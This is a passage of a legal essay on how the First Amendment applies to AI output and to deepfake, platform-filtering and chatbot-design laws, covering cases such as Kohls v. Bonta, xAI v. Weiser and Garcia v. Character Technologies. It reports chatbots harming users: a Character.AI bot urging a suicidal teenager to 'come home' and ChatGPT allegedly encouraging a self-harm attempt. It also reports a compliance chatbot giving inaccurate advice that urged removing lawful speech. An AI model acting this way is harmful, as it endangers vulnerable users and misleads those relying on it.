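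The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It reasoned that making a wholly computer-generated image harms no child, so *Ferber* did not apply. The government argued that abusers might use such images to seduce children or feed their own desires, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a photograph was real. The Court answered that the link between the images and possible later crimes was too indirect to justify a ban, and that the state cannot suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech that resembles it.

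Prosecutors can still act against many AI images. Altering pictures of identifiable children harms real people, and *Ashcroft* left in place a ban on it that the challengers did not contest. Obscene images remain punishable whether or not they show a real child, and in 2003 Congress passed a law specifically against obscene images of children. An image that shows no real child and is not obscene remains protected. Lyons confirms this but wants the Court to reconsider because of AI.

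In 2025 a federal trial judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who keep obscene material at home. He let charges of producing and distributing the images go forward, and the government appealed the dismissal.

The reasoning in *Ashcroft* may be vulnerable. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but suggested that a ban might be justified if technology ever made it impossible to prove that real images were real. Prosecutors could also argue that synthetic images do have victims if the model that made them was trained on photographs of abuse. Stanford researchers found such photographs in a widely used training set in 2023.

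### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress used an output rule against sexual deepfakes of real people. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, has a criminal part and a removal procedure. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the criminal part prohibits "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, that it was not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm.

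This largely avoids the state-of-mind problem, because a person decided to post the image even if a model made it. But someone who makes a fake nude and shows it to nobody does not break this law. To close that gap, Minnesota has banned the tools used to make such images.

The person in the image, or someone acting for them, starts the removal procedure by sending the platform a signed request. The request must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and give contact details. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms had to have a procedure in place by May 19, 2026, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the law (FTC, 2026).

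The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation and invites the public to report platforms that fail to act. JURIST (2026) reported that the agency sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which make fake nudes.

The Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much. It can penalize a platform for leaving up an unlawful image, but it protects one that takes down a lawful image in good faith. It also sets no specific penalty for false requests. For a platform that receives thousands of requests, granting every one may be the safest policy.

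Many of the images are neither obscene nor defamatory, so the Act may have to survive strict scrutiny. A narrow law on this subject can do so. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota applied strict scrutiny to state bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, and upheld both.

### Election deepfakes

Output rules about elections have done much worse. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it a parody, but Governor Newsom said it should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes.

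California's AB 2839 prohibited distributing realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Parodies needed a disclaimer, and anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue for damages. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but held the law unconstitutional. He found that it discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one.

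California tried to rely on the exceptions for defamation and fraud, but AB 2839 lacked the elements that keep those exceptions narrow. Mendez replied that the law reached content merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and that damage to a candidate's electoral prospects is much vaguer than damage to a reputation. The fraud exception didn't fit either, because the law did not require that anyone had relied on the fake or suffered an injury.

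The second law, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million Californian users. They had to let residents report election deepfakes, respond to reports within 36 hours and remove prohibited fakes within 72 hours. They had to remove a fake only if they knew that it met the law's definition or were reckless about whether it did. In its appeal brief, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal group that represents some of the challengers, said that the video platform Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of video a day and knows of no software that can tell whether a clip is materially deceptive. The group said Rumble's reviewers would have had to find out what each candidate had actually said, including candidates for local office.

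Mendez struck down AB 2655 in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating online services as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the case is on appeal before the Ninth Circuit. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, lists a March 2026 brief but no decision.

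Other states have also lost. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The law prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the state had failed to show why teaching voters to recognize fakes would work less well than the law. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reported that another federal judge ruled in September 2026 for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law.

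Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no appeals court has upheld it. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks it can lose the nomination or office. Kohls sued, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without the parody label.

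In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* quotes the decision at length. The court found that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of his own to bring the case, because his parody labels took his videos outside the law's definition of a deepfake. Franson had standing, but the court held that her 16-month delay in challenging a law she had voted for justified denying a preliminary injunction. It left the First Amendment question to the trial court, where both can continue their case.

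### Texas and the duty to filter

The filtering rule in HB 18, a Texas social media law that took effect in September 2024, is a hybrid because it imposes a duty about process but defines that duty by content. It required platforms to "implement a strategy" to keep known minors from seeing content that promotes suicide, substance abuse, bullying and other harms. The trial court blocked the rule as content-based.

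On July 24, 2026, in the Fifth Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Judge Dana Douglas kept the filtering duty blocked under Section 230. Texas argued that it was penalizing platforms for lacking a proper strategy, and could do so even if no post had hurt anyone. Douglas looked instead at what the duty would make companies do, which was to monitor users' posts and remove some of them. She wrote that if Texas's argument worked, legislatures could turn lawsuits that Section 230 forbids into statutory duties.

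Douglas contrasted filtering with age checks. In an earlier case about pornographic websites, the court had written that "publishers do not filter audiences; they filter content." The panel lifted the block on HB 18's age-verification rule because the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas requirement in 2025.

Judge James Ho dissented on the filtering duty. He argued that because a platform's selection of posts is its own speech under *Moody*, a state that regulates the selection is not holding the platform liable for what users say. The majority replied that the First Amendment and Section 230 can protect the same editorial decision. The Third Circuit has taken a view closer to Ho's, so the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

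The decision also shows how hard it is for users to challenge excessive filtering. Students, an advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder feared that platforms would hide lawful material from teenagers. A YouTube executive had said the company might have to stop showing known minors anything mentioning self-harm. The court considered this too speculative to give the users standing, and it lifted the blocks they had won on two advertising rules. The filtering duty remains blocked while the case continues, but the appeals court did not decide whether the duty violates the First Amendment.

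A chatbot company would have a weaker defense under Section 230, because the statute covers information that someone else provides and a chatbot composes its own replies. A state that imposed a similar filtering duty on chatbot companies might therefore avoid the obstacle that stopped Texas, and the court would then have to decide the free-speech question.

### Who decides what is harmful?

Opponents of output rules fear most that officials will judge opinions. The Hawaii judge warned that the state's law let the enforcing agency assess risk according to its own "value judgments and biases", which could lead it to target particular viewpoints. A rule against misleading or biased chatbot answers would give officials similar discretion.

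The federal government already applies such a standard when it buys AI. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favor. If an agency cancels a contract because a model fails to comply, the vendor may have to pay for removing it. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

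The order does not ban the sale of biased chatbots to the public, and governments have wide freedom to choose what they buy. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain two. The order's examples of bias also come from one side of American politics, so its idea of neutrality reflects a political judgment.

China applies content rules directly to services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The measures prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, along with obscenity, violence and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report the matter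 to the authorities.

Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, companies test for compliance by assembling at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The method resembles ordinary safety testing, and a company could use it to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide, but in China it also stops chatbots from discussing political subjects that the government considers dangerous.

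An American legislature could not copy the political parts of those rules without violating the First Amendment. Defamation law also gives officials much less discretion, because the person suing must convince a court that a particular statement was false. The risk is greater with vague terms such as "harmful", "deceptive" or "biased".

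## The case that design rules are speech rules in disguise

Critics of design rules reply that officials can also judge opinions through product requirements, only less openly. Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, writes in *Regulating platform risk and design* that legislators want to restrict what she calls "lawful but awful" speech, which many people find offensive or dangerous. They cannot ban it directly because the law protects it, so some of them order platforms to improve their "systems", "design features" or "risk mitigation", and platforms respond by removing lawful material.

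Keller does not think every design law is a speech rule in disguise. Privacy and security laws often regulate design without changing the rules for speech, and competition laws that make large platforms work with rival services can do the same. Even a law about speech may regulate only procedure, for example by letting users appeal when a platform wrongly removes a post. In her view, a design law becomes a speech rule when it compels or encourages platforms to take down lawful speech. She concedes that well-meaning people often disagree about which laws do that.

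### What a compliance chatbot advised

To see how a platform might read such laws, Keller asked a version of ChatGPT customized as a "Trust & Safety Regulation expert" about the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress whose supporters say it regulates systems and not content. She told it she was planning to comply with the latest Senate version and asked, "What content do I need to prevent children from seeing?" The chatbot listed nine categories, including violence, dangerous challenges and cyberbullying. Much of this material is lawful. In 2011, for instance, the Supreme Court held that California could not restrict the sale of violent video games to minors.

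The similar list Keller got for California's Age-Appropriate Design Code included depictions of violence, substance abuse and misinformation. On the same day in 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled that part of the law turned companies into "censors for the state".

For Europe, she asked the chatbot how to reduce "detrimental effects on civic discourse and public security" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The phrase came from a letter that an EU commissioner had sent to X about its interview with Donald Trump. The chatbot advised her to act against "harmful content", a term that in EU debates includes lawful speech. It also recommended monitoring users' posts proactively, although EU law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to do so. It did not mention that the duties it described apply only to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU.

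These mistakes make the answers poor evidence of what the laws require. Keller's first question also assumed that some content should be blocked, because it asked only which content to block. But her main claim is only that the answers matter because they are plausible, and people reading a confusing law in a hurry may reach the same conclusions. That seems right, since a company facing penalties will often follow the most cautious advice it gets. Better evidence would come from asking several compliance lawyers a neutral question and checking what platforms removed.

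### Editorial choices

The legal argument rests partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the case about the Florida and Texas moderation laws. The Supreme Court compared a platform's feed to a newspaper's opinion page and to a parade, whose organizers may choose who marches. It said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expression, and that a state may not interfere just to get the mix of views it prefers. The Court did not need this passage to decide the case, but a majority joined it as guidance for the lower courts.

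*AI + 1A*, Barthold's (2026) paper for the think tank TechFreedom, extends the principle to AI. In his view, a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, decides what behavior to train the model toward, and sets guardrails that make it refuse some requests. His best example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People were angry because they thought the pictures expressed Google's opinions, and Google changed the system. FIRE likewise refers to a developer's "expressive design".

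Barthold also answers the argument that states may regulate a chatbot for safety because it is a product. A book is a product too, he argues, but nobody calls it defective because its message is dangerous. He accepts that states can regulate a chatbot's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. But he thinks a general "duty of care" for chatbots, which some recent AI bills borrow from the Kids Online Safety Act, amounts to a duty to censor.

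An older case shows how a rule about materials can be a rule about speech. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that large newspapers used, and defended the tax as unrelated to what they printed. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. Barthold writes that the tax was plainly meant to suppress expression, but the Court expressly declined to accuse the legislature of bad motives. It objected that the state had placed a special burden on the press, and on a few large papers in particular. A design rule can therefore be unconstitutional even if its sponsors care only about safety.

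### The right to receive information

The second doctrine protects the audience, so it may apply even if nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court did so because the law burdened Americans who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign publishers had no First Amendment rights.

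The card worked rather like a default setting, since readers could get everything by asking. But officials held back only one kind of political material, and readers had to tell the government they wanted it. So *Lamont* is a strong precedent against a default that hides one subject, but a weaker one against a default that turns off memory for every conversation.

*Smith v. California* (1959) concerned a bookseller convicted of stocking an obscene book. The Court held that a state may not make booksellers liable for books whose contents they do not know, because they would then sell only books they had inspected and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold uses the case to answer the argument that users have a right only to what chatbots still produce after the state regulates them. If a penalty makes a developer suppress lawful replies, it restricts users as well as the developer.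 A state can still defend a content-neutral burden on users' right to receive those replies under intermediate scrutiny.

### Strict scrutiny for language models

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argues more broadly that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny, because a model's weights encode a huge collection of human writing that its developers selected. He treats the algorithms that use those weights to produce an answer separately. They mostly tell a computer how to do something, so he would usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws about them. His position is nearly the reverse of Mark and Scher's view that training algorithms are protected and weights are not.

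The legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue that model weights are not speech because machines create them and no human can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. He also points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

The Fox News example is a strong argument against a law that tells developers which sources to use, but a much weaker one against a law that requires safety tests for every model above a certain size, because the developer can still train on whatever it likes. Paradis also assumes that a law on the resolution of images or the tone of music would face strict scrutiny. But in *Ward*, the Central Park bandshell case, the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a rule about volume.

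### Which design choices express a view?

xAI, the maker of Grok, has taken the editorial argument as far as it can go. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges a Colorado law on AI discrimination, the company says: "Every choice that xAI makes when developing Grok is an expressive act."

Some of its examples are convincing. Grok's system instructions express views about journalism and politics, because they tell the model to assume that opinions from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well supported. But xAI also describes design choices that mostly make the product work, such as fine-tuning, a later stage of training, to stop a model from inventing facts or ignoring instructions, and filters that check for phone numbers.

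One example in xAI's complaint shows how easily people can mistake a malfunction for an opinion. A blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Grok said to drive, and the other three said to walk. The complaint attributes their answer to "some form of eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that they overlooked the need to bring the car.

Features that hold users' attention are harder to classify. The majority in *Moody* expressly declined to rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave and apply none of the platform's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about this problem. She contrasted an algorithm that carries out people's decision to remove a particular message with one that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also imagined a platform whose owners ask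 a language model to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful, and she asked whether any human being had made an expressive choice in that case. She did not answer, but several courts have since relied on her question, including the one that heard the *Garcia* case against Character.AI.

Barthold thinks that any human choice, however early, is enough for free-speech protection if the final product is expressive. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and a librarian does not know every opinion in the library. These comparisons are good reasons to protect a finished painting or a collection of books, but they don't show that every step in making one is expressive. A fire code, for example, can apply to artists' studios without regulating painting.

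Barrett's question seems most useful when a court applies it to one design choice at a time. If a developer writes a policy on how its model should discuss abortion, people have made an expressive choice even though the model generates the words. A developer that trains a model only to keep users talking has expressed no view on abortion, and its model may agree with users on both sides. That developer has a weak claim under *Moody*, but its users may still have their own claim if a law changes what the chatbot tells them.

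### Colorado and "truthful outputs"

The federal government has adopted part of this argument. President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on December 11, opposes state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify such laws and withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also required officials to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety.

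The order named Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as an example. The act required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The term covered unlawful differences in how the system treated or affected people according to race, age, disability and similar traits. The act exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

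xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law was content-based because it covered AI output about job applications but not about protein folding, and that the exemption for diversity favored a viewpoint. It also claimed that every way of complying would require changes to Grok's training data, architecture or fine-tuning. For example, a developer might add the sentence "she worked as an engineer" to data that already contained "he worked as an engineer".

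That last claim is doubtful, because the complaint itself mentions research on reducing bias by changing the system instructions. An employer could put such instructions in a hiring tool without affecting what Grok tells anyone else. Barthold, who generally opposes regulating AI output, agrees that a state can forbid using a language model to discriminate in hiring. xAI's argument is stronger if Colorado's law would have made it change the model everyone uses.

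No court has ruled on these arguments. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint relied on equal protection, not free speech. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement with both sides' consent, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement law that focuses on transparency and consumer rights and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The privacy group EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The suspension also covers the new law, and xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction.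 The state scheduled a hearing on those rules for October 26, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

The government's remedy has drawn the same objection as Colorado's law. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed, as the order required, a policy statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains the theory that a company deceives consumers if it secretly distorts a model's answers toward an ideological goal or some other aim that users would not expect. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) and two allies replied that the statement would itself violate the First Amendment, because the agency would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. The objection has force, especially for predictions and recommendations, because it is hard to say what would make, for example,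 a recommendation to reject a job applicant "truthful".

### A test for disguise

Courts and legislators can test a design rule by asking whether a company could comply without changing which lawful ideas its users encounter. A duty to encrypt stored conversations passes easily, as does a one-hour limit on every session, which shortens all conversations alike. New York's S 5668, a bill that FIRE opposes, fails because it would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever they detect a user expressing possible thoughts of self-harm. The bill would make the shutdown depend on what the user says and cut off whatever lawful help the chatbot might have offered, although it looks like a rule about when the service operates.

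Keller's experiment suggests judging a design rule by what companies are likely to do in response. A legislature could ask engineers to list the changes that would satisfy a proposed duty. If every practical change is a topic filter, a refusal or retraining on a subject, the duty is a speech rule, even if its text mentions only "systems".

The test shows which kind of rule a legislature has written, but it doesn't determine whether the rule is constitutional. Sunstein's hypothetical 15-minute evening limit passes the test but would probably be unconstitutional. A rule that fails the test can survive strict scrutiny. Barthold thinks a requirement to refer suicidal users to a crisis line could conceivably survive, provided the chatbot is allowed to continue the conversation.

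Rules against flattery are the hardest to classify as design rules or speech rules. A Michigan bill would bar chatbots for minors that are foreseeably capable of prioritizing "validation of a user's beliefs", and Adam's Law targets excessive praise. A company could make its chatbot praise a child's poem less without hiding any idea. But if regulators objected to the chatbot agreeing with a teenager's politics, the company would have to change the opinions the teenager hears.

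## The case that AI output is not protected speech

If the First Amendment does not protect what a chatbot writes, it matters much less whether a rule is about design or speech. A state could directly ban replies that encourage self-harm with only a modest justification, and would gain little in court by regulating session lengths or memory instead. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, defends roughly this position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024).

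Salib worries mainly about catastrophes such as chemical attacks. Engineers cannot control a model's output precisely, so he thinks an effective safety law would also have to penalize a "buffer zone" of less dangerous replies. A law that broad might fail strict scrutiny. The incitement test, which requires intent, would be even harder to meet.

### Whose speech would it be?

Salib first considers whether the developer is the speaker. A video game can express its designer's ideas. In *Papers, Please*, the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state, and the designer had to choose scenes that conveyed a view of such states. The developer of a language model, however, wants a system that can write about almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI has a message to send about them. Models also state opinions that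 their developers reject, and developers don't usually regard this as a failure.

A developer who wanted to send a specific message this way would struggle, because no programmer writes a model's weights. Salib compares further training, which can give a model values or a style, to raising a child. A girl whose mother taught her to be kind may say she loves Aunt Jennifer even if her mother can't stand Aunt Jennifer, and nobody would take the girl's words as a statement by her mother.

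Salib also argues that the output is not the user's speech. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which is not in the traditional recipe. He argues that because the mistake was not his, the poem was not his either. He accepts that a user who publishes a model's text adopts it as her own speech, but the rules he has in mind would limit what a model produces, not what people publish afterwards.

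That leaves the model and the company. The model has no constitutional rights. Salib notes that foreigners abroad have none either, and a federal appeals court once said that a talking cat had none. Companies have free-speech rights only because the people who make them up do, so a company can't claim a right to words that are no person's speech.

The argument about developers works well for a topic like rootworms, but it is weaker where a company has written instructions on the subject, as xAI did when it told Grok what to assume about opinions in the media. Salib could reply that such an instruction only instills a value, but it is much more specific than teaching a child to be kind.

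### Two weaker kinds of protection

Salib thinks AI output fits two categories that the First Amendment protects less strongly. He does not conclude that governments may regulate it without limit.

Salib compares listening to AI output with listening to a speaker who has no rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist, but the government refused him entry. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the government had a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. Salib infers from these cases that a government may restrict AI output if it has a legitimate reason that is not a pretext.

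The other category is tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. A model that proofreads an essay or suggests an outline resembles a tool, and a law restricting such output would face intermediate scrutiny. One objection is that an official would have to read the output to apply the law. Salib responds by citing *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court treated a zoning rule for adult theaters as content-neutral because the city aimed to prevent crime, not to suppress the films.

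### The reply from listeners

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) had already set out much of the opposing case in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. Like Barthold, they see a developer's choices of training data and human feedback as a possible basis for protection, much like a newspaper's choice of reporters. But they concede that this reasoning may extend too far, since companies make many decisions that affect their speech, and they leave the question of developers' rights open.

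Volokh and colleagues put more weight on readers. Courts have protected advertising, corporate statements and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience, and people can learn at least as much from a chatbot. Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no constitutional rights himself. Volokh and colleagues give the example of a state law restricting AI output about abortion or climate change, which would keep readers from arguments they might find persuasive. They add that people use AI to write, so it deserves the same protection as a camera or a voice recorder.

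Sunstein takes a similar view of listeners. He also calls AI "the person's instrument", so on his view a government that forbids someone to create material with it is regulating that person. This fits a writer who asks AI to rewrite a paragraph better than it fits a teenager who asks it a question without knowing what it will say.

The dispute about listeners is largely about which precedents apply. Volokh and colleagues rely on *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, but Salib thinks the case was mainly about making dissidents identify themselves to the government. Sunstein considers *Kleindienst* "exceedingly narrow" because it concerned immigration. Salib responds by citing *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court gave much stronger protection to a foreign union organizer because he already lived in the United States and had rights as a speaker.

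*Bridges* shows that a speaker's rights can change the result of an immigration case, but not that listeners have weak rights outside immigration. *Pell* wasn't an immigration case, but it came from a prison, where officials also have unusual powers. A person reading a chatbot's reply at home is more like the people waiting for their mail in *Lamont*.

*Kleindienst* is also an uncomfortable model because it upheld a law that excluded people for advocating communism. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that without protection for output, a government could forbid chatbots to recognize more than two genders. Salib's requirement of a genuine and legitimate reason would stop some such laws, but it would protect output much less than strict scrutiny does.

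### Who has to prove that a person wrote it?

Branum (2026) also raises a practical objection in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. If the law protects human writing but not machine writing, someone has to tell them apart, and the law needs a default for when nobody can. Branum argues that the burden would fall mostly on people who write and read online.

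She imagines a state that requires a label on election messages written by machines but not on identical messages that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it is still drafting and posting its own messages. No existing tool could determine whether the volunteer's instruction makes each post human speech. Software that detects AI text is unreliable, and OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Records attached to a file can show that someone used an AI tool, but not whether a person adopted the words. A credential can prove that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may still be posting text from a model.

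Branum expects governments and platforms to settle for checking that a real person is present, which would make anonymous speech harder. A state might defend such checks by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping minors from material they have no right to see, and applied intermediate scrutiny. A state could similarly argue that it was only filtering out unprotected machine text.

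This objection is strong against laws about online posts of unknown origin but weak against a law about what ChatGPT may tell its users, because everyone knows where those replies come from. Branum accepts that the problem does not arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider, which is the kind of rule Salib mostly has in mind.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal judge in Florida considered whether AI output is speech in a lawsuit over a child's death. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations in her *Order* (2025). She had to assume the allegations were true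 because she was deciding whether to dismiss the case before trial.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually. He became withdrawn, quit a school basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he would come home to her. The chatbot urged him to do so as soon as possible, and he took his own life moments later.

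The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway first held that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer.

But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It pointed out that courts protect video games and social media, but Conway replied that the company had not explained how a chatbot resembles them. In her view, speech has to express something. She drew on Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a human makes an expressive choice when a language model determines which posts are removed. She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

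Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she had misused Barrett's opinion. Barrett was writing about how platforms select other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new words. Calvert also saw no reason to look for an editorial choice, since the company was relying on its users' right to receive speech. He thought the Supreme Court's 2011 decision on violent video games, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, settled whether chatbot output is speech, because it protected games for communicating ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, agrees and adds that courts have never required a human author.

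Calvert's point about users is persuasive. If the right belongs to the reader, it is unclear why the case should depend on whether someone at the company made an expressive choice. *Brown* supports him less, because designers plan what a game conveys, and Salib emphasizes this difference between games and AI output.

### The limit on product claims

Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since Garcia claimed that its design was defective. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and one court refused to apply product liability law to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But in a suit claiming that Lyft's app had distracted a driver, a Florida court accepted that the app was a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any idea it expressed.

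Conway followed that distinction. She let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She said the complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide related to content. The design complaints she listed were the failure to check ages, the lack of reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

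Her limit is less strict than it appears. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but that is true of almost any harmful reply that a better filter would have blocked. Two of her four design examples also depend on output. An inspector would have to read the replies to find the mannerisms, which included stuttering and saying "uhm". Nobody can build a setting that excludes indecent content without deciding what is indecent. If the law required either one, it would be a hybrid rule.

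Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the other claims proceed, including those against Google. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE filed a brief in support.

### What the settlement left undecided

ABC 17 News reported that a court filing of January 7, 2026 announced a settlement between Garcia and all the defendants, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The companies had not disclosed the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

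Conway therefore never decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. She held that the company could assert its users' rights, but did not hold that Garcia's claims would violate those rights. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Her order is a trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss, so other judges can consider it but do not have to follow it.

### Why plaintiffs plead design defects

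The ruling gave other families an obvious strategy. Garcia's lawyers said in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue was whether the language model was a defective product. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that the decision would bring more lawsuits but warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

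A claim about a system's design may survive even if a later court holds that the system's output is protected speech. In a strict product liability case, the plaintiff also does not have to prove that the company knew of the defect, whereas many claims about a chatbot's words fail because the plaintiff cannot prove the company's state of mind. Courts do not usually treat ideas as products, so a plaintiff who wants to use product law has to base the claim on something else, such as design. Unless a legislature changed product law, this would remain true even if Salib were right about the First Amendment, so design would then matter more to a parent filing a lawsuit than to a state writing a statute.

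Plaintiffs often describe the same events as both a design flaw and harmful output. In July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that a lack of safeguards had led ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage a suicide attempt, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A lack of safeguards sounds like a design flaw, but the alleged harm came from what the chatbot said.

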